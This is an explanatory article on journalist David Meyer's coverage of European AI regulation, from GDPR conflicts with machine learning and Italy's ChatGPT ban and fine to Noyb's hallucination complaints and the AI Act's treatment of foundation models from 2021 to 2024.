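# David Meyer's reporting on European AI regulation

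## David Meyer's career, his book and his way of writing

David Meyer is a South African technology journalist who lives in Berlin and covered European technology law for Fortune, the American business magazine. Two EU laws recur in his work on artificial intelligence: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers privacy, and the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU passed in 2024. Meyer published an article on the GDPR and machine learning on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and he was still reporting on plans to enforce the AI Act in late March 2025.

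Meyer's articles are a useful record of European AI policy because they span nearly seven years and he often wrote while a dispute was still open. Readers can compare his dated claims and forecasts with what happened later, though the articles don't replace the legal texts. His first degree was in English and archaeology, and he came to AI after years of covering telecoms companies and regulators.

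### Career

Meyer studied at the University of Cape Town and holds a master's degree from Bournemouth University. He has lived in Europe since the late 1990s. According to ZDNet, the technology news site that later employed him, he turned to journalism when he realised that he would not earn much from music. He worked behind the scenes for BBC radio and read the news on independent stations. He covered British telecoms at ZDNet for six years, and in 2012 he became European correspondent for Gigaom, another technology site, where he reported on Google's troubles with EU regulators.

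Politico Europe hired Meyer in April 2015 as a technology reporter in Berlin and wanted him to keep covering the Google story. Roush (2015) published the announcement in *Politico Europe hires economy, tech and media reporters*, which includes Meyer's earlier jobs as a medical secretary and toy demonstrator. By 2018 he was writing regularly for Fortune, for ZDNet again, and for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a body for people who handle privacy compliance. His IAPP contributor profile, *David Meyer*, lists his specialities as tech policy, rights and emerging technologies, and includes one article, about privacy law and antitrust law starting to overlap.

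Fortune now describes him as a former writer on its Europe team. The latest article on its author page, *David Meyer*, dates from 28 March 2025 and covers an attack by publishers, journalists and film producers on the plan for enforcing the AI Act. The page gives no date or reason for his departure. It shows that he wrote fifteen articles in a little over six weeks near the end of his time there, on subjects including Broadcom's share price and new defence companies that hope to profit from Europe's rearmament. Five of the fifteen deal with the EU's treatment of technology companies.

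### *Control Shift* and *Connected Rights*

In November 2017, six months before the GDPR took effect, Meyer self-published *Control Shift: How Technology Affects You and Your Rights*, a 256-page paperback for readers without technical training. It covers subjects from media upheavals and mass surveillance to artificial intelligence. According to the book's description, which Meyer probably wrote himself since he was also the publisher, technology is changing who controls whom. Meyer (2017) wants societies to decide urgently how to make it work for ordinary people, "rather than for those who want to wield power over us". He fears that if they put the decision off, they will soon be unable to protect human rights that earlier generations fought for.

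The plan of the book follows from that worry. Meyer begins with rights that people already hold and asks what technology does to them, rather than beginning with a product and asking what it is worth. SCL's *Book Review* (2018), written for the Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, describes this approach as "rights-based", with a strong focus on privacy and a good deal on freedom of expression and property. For example, online tracking that makes advertising slightly cheaper looks harmless, even helpful, to someone adding up costs and benefits, but someone who starts from privacy wants to know who agreed to it.

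On surveillance, Meyer contrasts what companies do with what governments do. It is a sensible pairing, since a state can demand records that a company collected for its own commercial reasons. He also takes up false news, where any remedy has to leave room for free speech, and the legal shields that protect online platforms from liability for what their users post. Another subject is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms, which he follows through several jurisdictions. (American regulators voted to repeal their own net neutrality rules less than three weeks after the book came out. Books of this kind date fast.)

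*Control Shift* ends with steps that companies and individuals can take. SCL's reviewer thought some were practical enough to adopt immediately and others "a little more hopeful and thought-provoking". The reviewer mentions no proposals to legislators, who are central to the European disputes Meyer later covered.

The review is warm throughout. The reviewer, who already followed the field closely, found the book a useful reminder of how much had happened and thought it would be a superb introduction for a newcomer. The reviewer counted it as a strength that "no individual topic is examined in great detail", because long books on each subject already existed and Meyer was offering a brief look at many.

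One friendly review is thin evidence of a book's quality, but its remark about detail matters here because it limits what readers can learn about AI from *Control Shift*. AI is one of the book's many subjects, and the reviewer does not mention it. Meyer was also writing five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to a mass public, and more than three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The book is decent evidence of the values he brought to the later arguments, but only his journalism shows the positions he took in them.

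Around the same time he wrote a weekly newsletter, *Connected Rights*. In 2018 the Belgian conference And Leuven mentioned it in a short biography that introduced Meyer as a "journalist and privacy consultant".

The description of Meyer as a consultant is a reason to read his early GDPR coverage with a little care. Privacy consultants advise organisations on how to handle personal data, and the GDPR made that advice a good deal more valuable. A journalist with a stake in that trade has some reason, perhaps a slight one, to treat the law as important and workable. However, Leuven named no clients, and neither Fortune nor the IAPP mentions consulting in its profile of him. The description does not establish a conflict of interest in any particular article.

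### Telling Meyer's opinions from other people's

Most of what Meyer wrote for Fortune was either news or newsletter essays, and readers who confuse the two will attribute to him opinions he never expressed.

In his news articles, Meyer mostly reports what others claim. On 26 March 2025 Fortune ran one under the headline "Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn". Without its last three words, which attribute the demand to some politicians, the headline would look like that of an editorial by Meyer. He was already working this way in 2018, in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem and Europe's New Data Protection Law*, where he quotes an academic's warning that the GDPR would make life very difficult for developers of machine learning. A reporter's choice of subject and of people to quote can still reveal something about the reporter, but it is weak evidence, since reporters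 often cover a story because an editor asked for it or because it happened that day.

The essays appeared in Data Sheet, a daily newsletter on business technology that Nusca (2014) launched for Fortune. For most of Meyer's time on it, issues opened with a signed essay, followed by short news items, a quotation or an extract from another publication, links to recent Fortune articles and a lighter item.

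Carpenter (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Wall Street are finally meeting in the middle*, shows how the essays mixed reporting with opinion. Jacob Carpenter, then the newsletter's main writer, began with a 24% jump in the shares of Meta, the owner of Facebook. He summarised the company's results, quoted Zuckerberg and a financial analyst, and explained that Meta would cut costs without giving up its virtual-reality projects. He then gave his own view that both sides had compromised and were better off for it. The opinion comes within a few lines of the reporting, and readers have to notice the shift themselves.

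That was Carpenter's last issue. He handed Data Sheet to a rotating group led by Meyer and three colleagues, and Meyer soon became its regular writer. In October 2023, Oreskovic (2023) introduced himself in *AI moves fast. Let's hope it doesn't break things* as "filling in for David today". Meyer's name is on twelve of the fourteen issues in Fortune's *Data Sheet* archive between 26 August and 13 September 2024.

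The headlines show how far the essays departed from news style. Meyer's issue of 29 August 2024, published after results from the chip maker Nvidia, had a headline with the judgement that the shares might be down but "there's no fundamental reason for that". The judgement isn't attributed to anyone else, so it is Meyer's or possibly an editor's, since editors often write headlines. A sentence in the body of a signed essay is always safer to quote as his view.

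An issue's byline may not show who wrote each part. In August 2023 Sternlicht (2023) signed an essay on two media entrepreneurs, while Meyer wrote and selected the news items underneath. The issue of 13 September 2024, *What Friday the 13th taught me about AI hallucinations*, is more misleading. Fortune lists Meyer as its author, but Allie Garfinkle signed the essay, which describes how two chatbots dodged a simple question about technology history. Meyer wrote only the rest of the issue. Hallucination, which usually means false information that a generative model presents as fact, became a serious problem in European privacy law, so someone looking for Meyer's views on it could easily quote Garfinkle by mistake. Both issues came out on a Friday, as did the two in the 2024 run that carry other writers' names.

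The old format ended with that issue. The following Monday, *That new new thing* (Nusca, 2024) relaunched Data Sheet as a set of short items by several writers, with no long opening essay. Meyer kept writing for Fortune, but all fifteen of his articles from February and March 2025 ran in its technology section, outside the newsletter. His first-person judgements are therefore easiest to find between February 2023 and September 2024, when the EU finished negotiating and adopted the AI Act. They are much scarcer for early 2025, when American pressure on Europe's rules was one of his main subjects.

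### The two laws and how the EU makes them

The GDPR governs personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. An organisation that collects, stores or uses such data needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent. Another is the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's rights and interests outweigh them. The organisation must also have a definite purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose and keep the data accurate. People can ask for a copy of their data, demand corrections and, in many circumstances, have the data erased.

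These duties also apply to companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU. National data protection authorities, such as Italy's Garante, enforce them and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European base normally takes the lead. For many of the large American technology companies, that country is Ireland.

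People disagreed from the start about how GDPR would affect AI. Shortly before the law took effect, Fox Business' *How GDPR Will Impact the AI Industry* described both the fear that stricter rules would hamper innovation and the hope that they would make AI more reliable and easier to trust.

The AI Act applies whether or not a system handles personal data, and it places stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk systems are those used where they can harm safety or rights, as in recruitment or policing. Their developers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Many other systems face only transparency duties, such as letting people know when they are talking to a chatbot, or no new duties at all.

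A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models usable for many tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Earlier drafts and much of the press called them "foundation models". Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers. A code of practice, drawn up under the Commission's AI Office, explains how GPAI developers can comply.

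The two laws often apply to the same product. A company that sells software for sorting job applications has to think about the GDPR when it handles applicants' details and the AI Act when it designs, tests and documents the software.

Both laws went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each work out their own position on it. In the Council, a law normally needs the support of 55% of the member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so Germany, France and Italy together need only one ally.

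Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council, with the Commission taking part, usually settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and then both institutions vote on the compromise. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so they apply directly in every member country without needing a national law. The AI Act took a little over three years, from April 2021 to May 2024, and its text changed a great deal in that time. When a news story from those years mentions what "Europe" plans to require of AI companies, it may mean the Commission's draft, the Parliament's demands, the governments' position or the final deal. The story's date is often the quickest way to tell which.

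## Can generative AI comply with European data protection law?

Three of Meyer's articles directly address this question. In 2018 he described where the GDPR and machine learning conflict. In 2023 he covered the first national ban on ChatGPT, and in 2024 he accepted that OpenAI probably could not correct a false statement about one man's birthday. He quoted a lawyer at Noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, who said that current chatbots cannot comply with the law, but he never made that claim about generative AI himself.

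### Five duties and machine learning

For the 2018 article, Meyer relied on Lilian Edwards, a law professor then at the University of Strathclyde. He explained that machine learning systems improve by consuming data, and listed five duties that are hard to reconcile with this. He didn't cite the law's article numbers, but each duty clearly corresponds to a provision.

| Duty | GDPR article | Conflict with training on large data sets |
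| --- | --- | --- |
| State a purpose for collecting data and keep to it | 5(1)(b) | Developers reuse text that people published for other reasons, and cannot foresee every use of the model |
| Collect and keep only what the purpose requires | 5(1)(c) and 5(1)(e) | Models usually improve with more data, and developers keep data sets to train again |
| Tell people what data the company holds on them | 15 | A company can search its files for a name, but cannot list what a trained model has absorbed about that person |
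| Correct or delete data on request | 16 and 17 | Editing a training file does not change a model that has already learned from it |
| Explain the logic of automated decisions | 22, with 13 to 15 | The output depends on a vast number of learned numerical values, and nobody wrote the rules |

Edwards also argued that companies could not rely on consent or on a claim to have anonymized the data. People cannot lawfully consent to purposes that nobody has told them about, and she warned that anyone who combines enough large data sets can re-identify almost everybody.

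Meyer's summary is stricter than the law in three places. First, he wrote that companies may not use data for anything beyond the stated purpose, but Article 5 prohibits only further uses that are incompatible with that purpose. Second, he wrote that companies need explicit consent for sensitive data, such as health or religion, but Article 9 has other exceptions, including one for facts that people have plainly made public themselves. Third, the duty to explain mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, so most chatbot answers fall outside it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used a person's data to reach such a decision, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

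Meyer himself predicted at the start of the article that AI was "about to hit a major blockage", but companies kept training ever larger models, and almost five years passed before a regulator blocked ChatGPT. Edwards's analysis has held up better than his forecast, since regulators later raised several of her points against OpenAI.

He quoted nobody who thought the law itself was the problem, though others had already published that argument. Two months earlier, in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, Wallace and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had also written that the GDPR and AI conflict, and concluded that the EU should reform the GDPR. They argued that the provisions that limit AI do little to protect consumers, sometimes harm them, and put European firms behind rivals in North America and Asia. Foreign companies that serve Europeans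 have to obey the same law, which qualifies the argument about rivals, but they can build their products at home first and face European law afterwards. OpenAI later described its own history in much this way.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy laws*, Meyer (2023) set out the regulator's four complaints. OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it had used for training, what it was doing with that data. It had identified no legal basis for the training. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13.

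OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy but said it believed it complied with the GDPR. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company worked to reduce personal data in its training sets because it wanted its AI to "learn about the world, not about private individuals".

Meyer was right to call false information a "novel legal hurdle" for generative AI, but the provision behind it is not as obscure as he thought. Accuracy is one of the GDPR's basic principles, listed alongside purpose limitation, and EU law has required it since 1995. He attributed the regulator's urgency to a growing panic about powerful AI, citing that week's open letter calling for a six-month pause in development. The Garante, however, traced its investigation to a bug on 20 March that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details, including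 those of 440 people in Italy.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended its investigation, also records how the ban ended. On 11 April 2023 the authority offered to suspend it on nine conditions. OpenAI had to choose either consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on users' data, let people object to the use of their data, and give them a way to have false information corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. So a year before Noyb took up the same problem, a regulator had allowed for the possibility that OpenAI could not correct its model.

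OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis, published new privacy information and an objection form, and restored the service. It later told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for initial training came from public sources. It said it could not exclude all personal information in advance because models need some of it to learn how language works and to answer questions. It corrected errors where possible by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. When that failed, it kept the person's information out of the answers.

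The investigation continued anyway. Chan (2024), in *ChatGPT accused of violating EU data privacy rules by Italian regulators*, reported that the regulators sent OpenAI a formal notice of breaches in January 2024, and that OpenAI replied that its practices were in line with the GDPR.

### Max Schrems's birthday

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded Noyb, brought lawsuits that twice led the EU's top court to strike down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to show him what data the company held. On 29 April 2024, Noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. In *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'*, Schrems confirmed to Meyer (2024) that he was the complainant.

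Meyer reported that Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT giving the wrong date and that the company had told him this was impossible. Noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) gives a more exact account, in which OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could filter answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything about him. That is a poor remedy for a public figure and for anyone with a legitimate reason to look him up. Noyb also said that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data it processed or where the data came from.

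Meyer thought OpenAI's position "sounds about right" and gave three technical reasons.

Meyer began by explaining that a chatbot produces the words most likely to fit a response and, as he put it, has no concept of truth. When someone asks for a birthday, the model doesn't look it up in a record, so it can generate a plausible date whether or not it ever learned the real one. This explains why errors happen, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could do nothing about them. Developers can train a model to respond that it lacks information, and Noyb complained in part that ChatGPT guessed instead.

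Meyer also pointed to the opacity of training. Each document slightly changes an enormous number of values inside the model, so an engineer can't open the entry for Schrems and edit the date. The same opacity makes it hard to trace an answer to a source. It is a weaker excuse for failing to answer a request for access, since OpenAI can keep records of what it trained on, as Noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf pointed out. (The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary won't tell Schrems what OpenAI holds on him.)

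His remaining reason was that a model cannot simply forget data it was trained on. This is true but may not be the obstacle here. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) stresses that a hallucination is new information, not a copy of an error in the training data. If no document contained the wrong birthday, OpenAI has nothing to delete. Removing documents about Schrems could even make the model guess more often.

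Noyb held that none of this mattered legally. De Graaf argued that a system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". In her view, the company must either meet its legal duties or stop that use of the product.

The text of the GDPR mostly supports her. Article 16 grants a right to correction and has no exception for technical difficulty. But Article 5 requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to fix inaccurate data, and accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is meant to generate text, not to serve as a record of birthdays. A month after the complaint, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, leaned towards Noyb's position. Its preliminary view was that technical impossibility could not excuse a breach, and that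 users were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as fact.

Jansen, who works for Volkswagen, and Meyerdierks, who works for a law firm, raise the prior question of whether every hallucination about a real person is personal data. They answer that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. That could protect a company whose chatbot writes an obvious satire, but it would help much less if the chatbot gave a wrong date in reply to a plain question.

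### What a developer can do about a false statement

Noyb's second complaint is a more serious example. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) announced the complaint to the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

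By then the chatbot had stopped repeating the story, because OpenAI had updated it to search the web when users asked about a person. Search helps most with people who have accurate pages about them, and a private citizen may have none.

A filter is a cheaper option that stops certain answers from reaching the user but leaves the model unchanged. Noyb rejects it as a full remedy because the GDPR covers data that a company processes internally as well as data that it displays. This argument is stronger for information that a model has memorised than for a date that it makes up each time.

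A developer can be certain of removing someone's data by deleting it from the training set and training a new model from scratch. That is far too expensive to repeat for each request, so researchers on machine unlearning look for shortcuts. In one method, developers divide the training data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This suits small systems better than a single large language model. In another method, developers adjust a finished model until it does badly on the unwanted material and, ideally, no worse on everything else. Researchers have often recovered the material with a little further training or a differently worded prompt, so a developer who uses this method can't easily prove that the data is gone.

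Even a fully retrained model could invent something new and false about the same person. So although a developer can usually suppress a false statement that someone has reported, it can't promise that the model will never produce another. Developers can therefore do more than Meyer implied with the word "impossible", but still less than Article 16 seems to require. Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order fine-tuning, although it also argued that only full retraining would give Holmen certainty.

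### Meyer's forecast and the Italian fine

In the 2024 essay, Meyer thought it "quite possible" that regulators would eventually make OpenAI restrict what its models say about people in Europe. He wrote that they might also require the company to deal with errors in its training data and, at worst, might fine it up to 4% of its global revenue. He warned that GDPR cases move slowly.

Six months later the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 revenue. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal data* reported the announcement in December 2024 and quoted the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before it began training, not that the training could never have been lawful. OpenAI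 answered that ChatGPT had started as a research preview, that the GDPR did not apply to the company before Europeans began using the service, and that it had begun to document its legitimate interests in January 2023. The authority replied that a company must comply before it processes the data, even if it does not expect its product to succeed.

The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for failings over the legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 breach to it. The other €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for failing to run a proper public information campaign. OpenAI had given a newspaper interview and bought advertisements in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The fine did not cover hallucinations, and the Garante referred the question of accuracy to the Irish regulator, which had become OpenAI's lead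 authority on 15 February 2024.

That date also invalidated the rest of the decision. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the entire decision. The judge decided the case on one of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante should have handed over any unfinished case once Ireland took the lead. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by then. The judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently, and relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up a European base during an investigation.

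The allegations remain open and the Irish authority will presumably take them up, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). But legal scholars argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If so, no European regulator can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. The judge's full reasoning was published on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante had been waiting for it before deciding whether to appeal.

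The complaints about hallucinations have moved even more slowly. Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish security researcher, complained to his national authority in 2023 about false biographical details, and he told Meyer in 2024 that he was happy that others shared his concerns. Only the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Noyb expected from the start that regulators would handle Schrems's complaint through EU cooperation, and as of October 2026 the Irish authority was handling Holmen's.

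Meyer's forecast has therefore not come true as he stated it, but his warning about slow justice has held up well. Regulators have had more success without fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the 2023 ban for OpenAI's privacy notice and its opt-out from training. It also says the Irish authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with better ways to object and filters on its models' output, which is close to what Meyer had predicted for OpenAI.

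The talks with Meta also led the Irish authority to ask the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the board adopted in December 2024. The board said a developer may rely on legitimate interests if it has a lawful and specific interest, needs the personal data to pursue it, and does not override the rights of the people concerned. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant that someone could extract personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary prompts. If training broke the law, an authority may order the developer to delete data or even the model. The board did not address sensitive data, the reuse of data for new purposes or automated decisions, all of which Edwards had raised in 2018.

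### Changing the law instead

Wallace and Castro's 2018 position has since gained support in Brussels. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) highlighted a provision that would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI systems, subject to safeguards. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the EDPB objected that the new wording went beyond the Court of Justice's case law.

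The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government chaired the talks, defended the text as a simplification that maintains high standards of privacy.

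Noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the same text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to Noyb, the law would assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for posts they wrote decades ago and even if they were never its customers. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company has to justify that claim for each use. Noyb is campaigning against the change and describes it in stark terms, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also concludes that the governments would open personal data to AI training and weaken data protection.

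None of this is law yet. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores politicians on privacy, counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the GDPR changes. Even if the governments' text on AI passed unchanged, it would mainly settle whether a company may use personal data for AI. The company would still have to keep the data accurate and let people access and correct it, so Schrems could still complain about an incorrect birth date.

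## How the AI Act should treat large models, 2021 to 2024

Legislators spent much of 2023 arguing about whether the AI Act should regulate models, such as GPT-4, or only apps, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its own models, and other companies pay to build products on them too. If the duties fall on GPT-4, OpenAI meets them once for everybody. If they fall only on apps, a small company that uses GPT-4 to sort job applications has to answer for a model it cannot inspect.

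Meyer covered the argument in five Data Sheet essays between March 2023 and March 2024. He thought ChatGPT had made the Commission's original proposal outdated, and he described a late compromise on models as weak. When the law passed, he did not say whether he thought it was good.

The table shows what each version would have required of OpenAI. It follows Meyer's accounts, with corrections where the legal texts differ.

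| Version | GPT-4 (the model) | ChatGPT (the app) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | No duties | Tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Council's text, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk duties, if it could form part of a high-risk system | The same, and tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Assess and reduce risks before release; summarise copyrighted training data | Label its output as AI-generated |
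| French, German and Italian plan, November 2023 | Self-regulation | Binding duties for high-risk uses |
| Political deal, December 2023 | Documentation and a training summary; testing and security if it poses a systemic risk | Documentation and a training summary |
| Act as passed, March 2024 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary; testing, security and incident reports if it poses a systemic risk | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; high-risk duties only for high-risk uses |

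### Drafts from before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use. Fortune's AI editor, not Meyer, wrote the magazine's main report on it, *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation* (Kahn, 2021). The report listed the high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control, and quoted supporters and critics. None of the people quoted mentioned models that can do many jobs, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before.

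Meyer (2021) wrote about the proposal two months later and didn't mention large models or chatbots either. His article, *Europe's privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*, reported that the EU's privacy regulators wanted to outlaw live facial recognition in every publicly accessible place, including shops and stadiums. The Commission had proposed to treat it as high-risk and to stop the police from using it, with some exceptions. Meyer expected the institutions to spend "the next year or two" on the law's final form, but they took almost three years.

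Meyer returned to the proposal in a Fortune newsletter essay in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that the Commission had not dealt with general-purpose systems and had mentioned chatbots only to give them "minimum transparency obligations". EPIC's *European Commission Proposes Risk-Based AI Regulation, Banning ‘Unacceptable’ Uses* (2021) describes that duty as giving people notice when they interact with certain types of AI. So OpenAI would have had to tell ChatGPT's users that they were talking to a machine, but would have had no obligations for GPT-4 itself. Meyer found this "somewhat antiquated" and inadequate.

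In the same essay he judged that the EU was making law "inappropriately slow[ly]" for such a fast-moving technology, but that the delay might turn out to be useful. He was right on both counts. The Parliament had not yet settled its position when ChatGPT appeared, so it could write rules for large models into the bill. If the EU had passed the Commission's version in 2022, it would have needed an amendment to add them. However, the rules for GPAI models did not apply until August 2025, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, and by then OpenAI had moved on to newer models.

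The Council adopted its version on 6 December 2022, less than a week after that launch. Meyer overstated its effect when he reported that general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk purposes would "need to be regulated like high-risk systems themselves". Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains that the governments chose not to apply the high-risk rules directly. The Commission would first have studied the effects and then specified in a separate act how the rules should apply. A developer could also have avoided the rules by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. OpenAI might therefore have had very few obligations for GPT-4, at least for a few years.

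Meyer was fairer to the Council's critics. They thought its definition of general-purpose AI was too vague and the legal liabilities it proposed were too heavy for open-source projects, whose volunteers can't know who will use their models or for what.

### What the Parliament wanted

The two members leading the Parliament's work on the bill, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, proposed much tougher rules in March 2023. Under their plan, Meyer wrote, OpenAI would have had to let outside auditors examine GPT-4's performance, predictability, safety and even its interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why it produces a given answer. OpenAI would also have had to look for biases in the model's training data and document any risks it could not reduce. A company that substantially modified the model and then distributed it would have taken on the same duties, and Meyer presumed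 this would include Microsoft.

Meyer concluded that the Parliament and the Council were "on roughly the same page" and that meaningful regulation was on its way. Both wanted rules for general-purpose AI, but they agreed on less than it seemed, because the Council had put off deciding what those rules would be.

The full Parliament voted on its text on 14 June 2023. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, considered a new article on foundation models the most important part for generative AI companies. Under this article, OpenAI would have had to assess GPT-4's possible effects on health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and deal with any problems, before releasing it. OpenAI would also have had to label what the model produced and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. Meyer called the summary "a potentially tall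 order" for a company that had scraped the internet indiscriminately.

Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* described a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Tudorache and Benifei had defined general-purpose AI in almost the same words in March.

Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* covers two points that Meyer left out. Developers would have had to register their models in an EU database, and a foundation model would not have counted as high-risk by default. The Parliament was creating duties for models that were separate from the list of high-risk uses.

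That day, Meyer thought the final law might be ready before the end of the year, and he expected big technology companies to lobby national governments about the rules for large language models. Both forecasts came true, although European start-ups did some of the most effective lobbying.

### The November reversal

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and they needed only one ally to block the law. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under their plan the law would cover ChatGPT, for example, but developers would regulate themselves on GPT-4.

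His example makes the plan sound a little stricter than it was. The binding rules were for high-risk applications. They would have covered ChatGPT if an employer had used it to rank job applicants, for example, but not its ordinary use as a chatbot.

The three governments had a reasonable case. The Commission had designed the Act around uses because the same technology can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. GPT-4, for example, can't cause discrimination until someone uses it. Rules for models also weigh most heavily on the few companies that build them, and Europe was trying to develop some of its own.

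Only a model's developer can fix some of its faults. A company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4, for example, cannot retrain the model or find out what went into it. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament whom Meyer quoted, argued that even self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. Musicians, writers and other creative workers also wanted binding rules, because they hoped to learn whose work the developers had used.

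Meyer doubted that the governments were acting on principle and wrote that their motives were "likely a lot closer to home". Germany was a keen supporter of Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg AI company backed by SAP and Bosch. In France, Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until the year before, was leading the lobbying for Mistral, a Paris start-up he had helped to found. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, publicly objected to former ministers lobbying on their old subjects.

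This explanation is plausible, and Meyer hedged it properly, but it has a gap because he named no Italian company. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* also found that Mistral and Aleph Alpha pressed their governments, but it puts more of the blame on American companies. Industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year, and Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. The article is advocacy, and meetings don't prove influence, but these figures suggest that American companies had excellent access.

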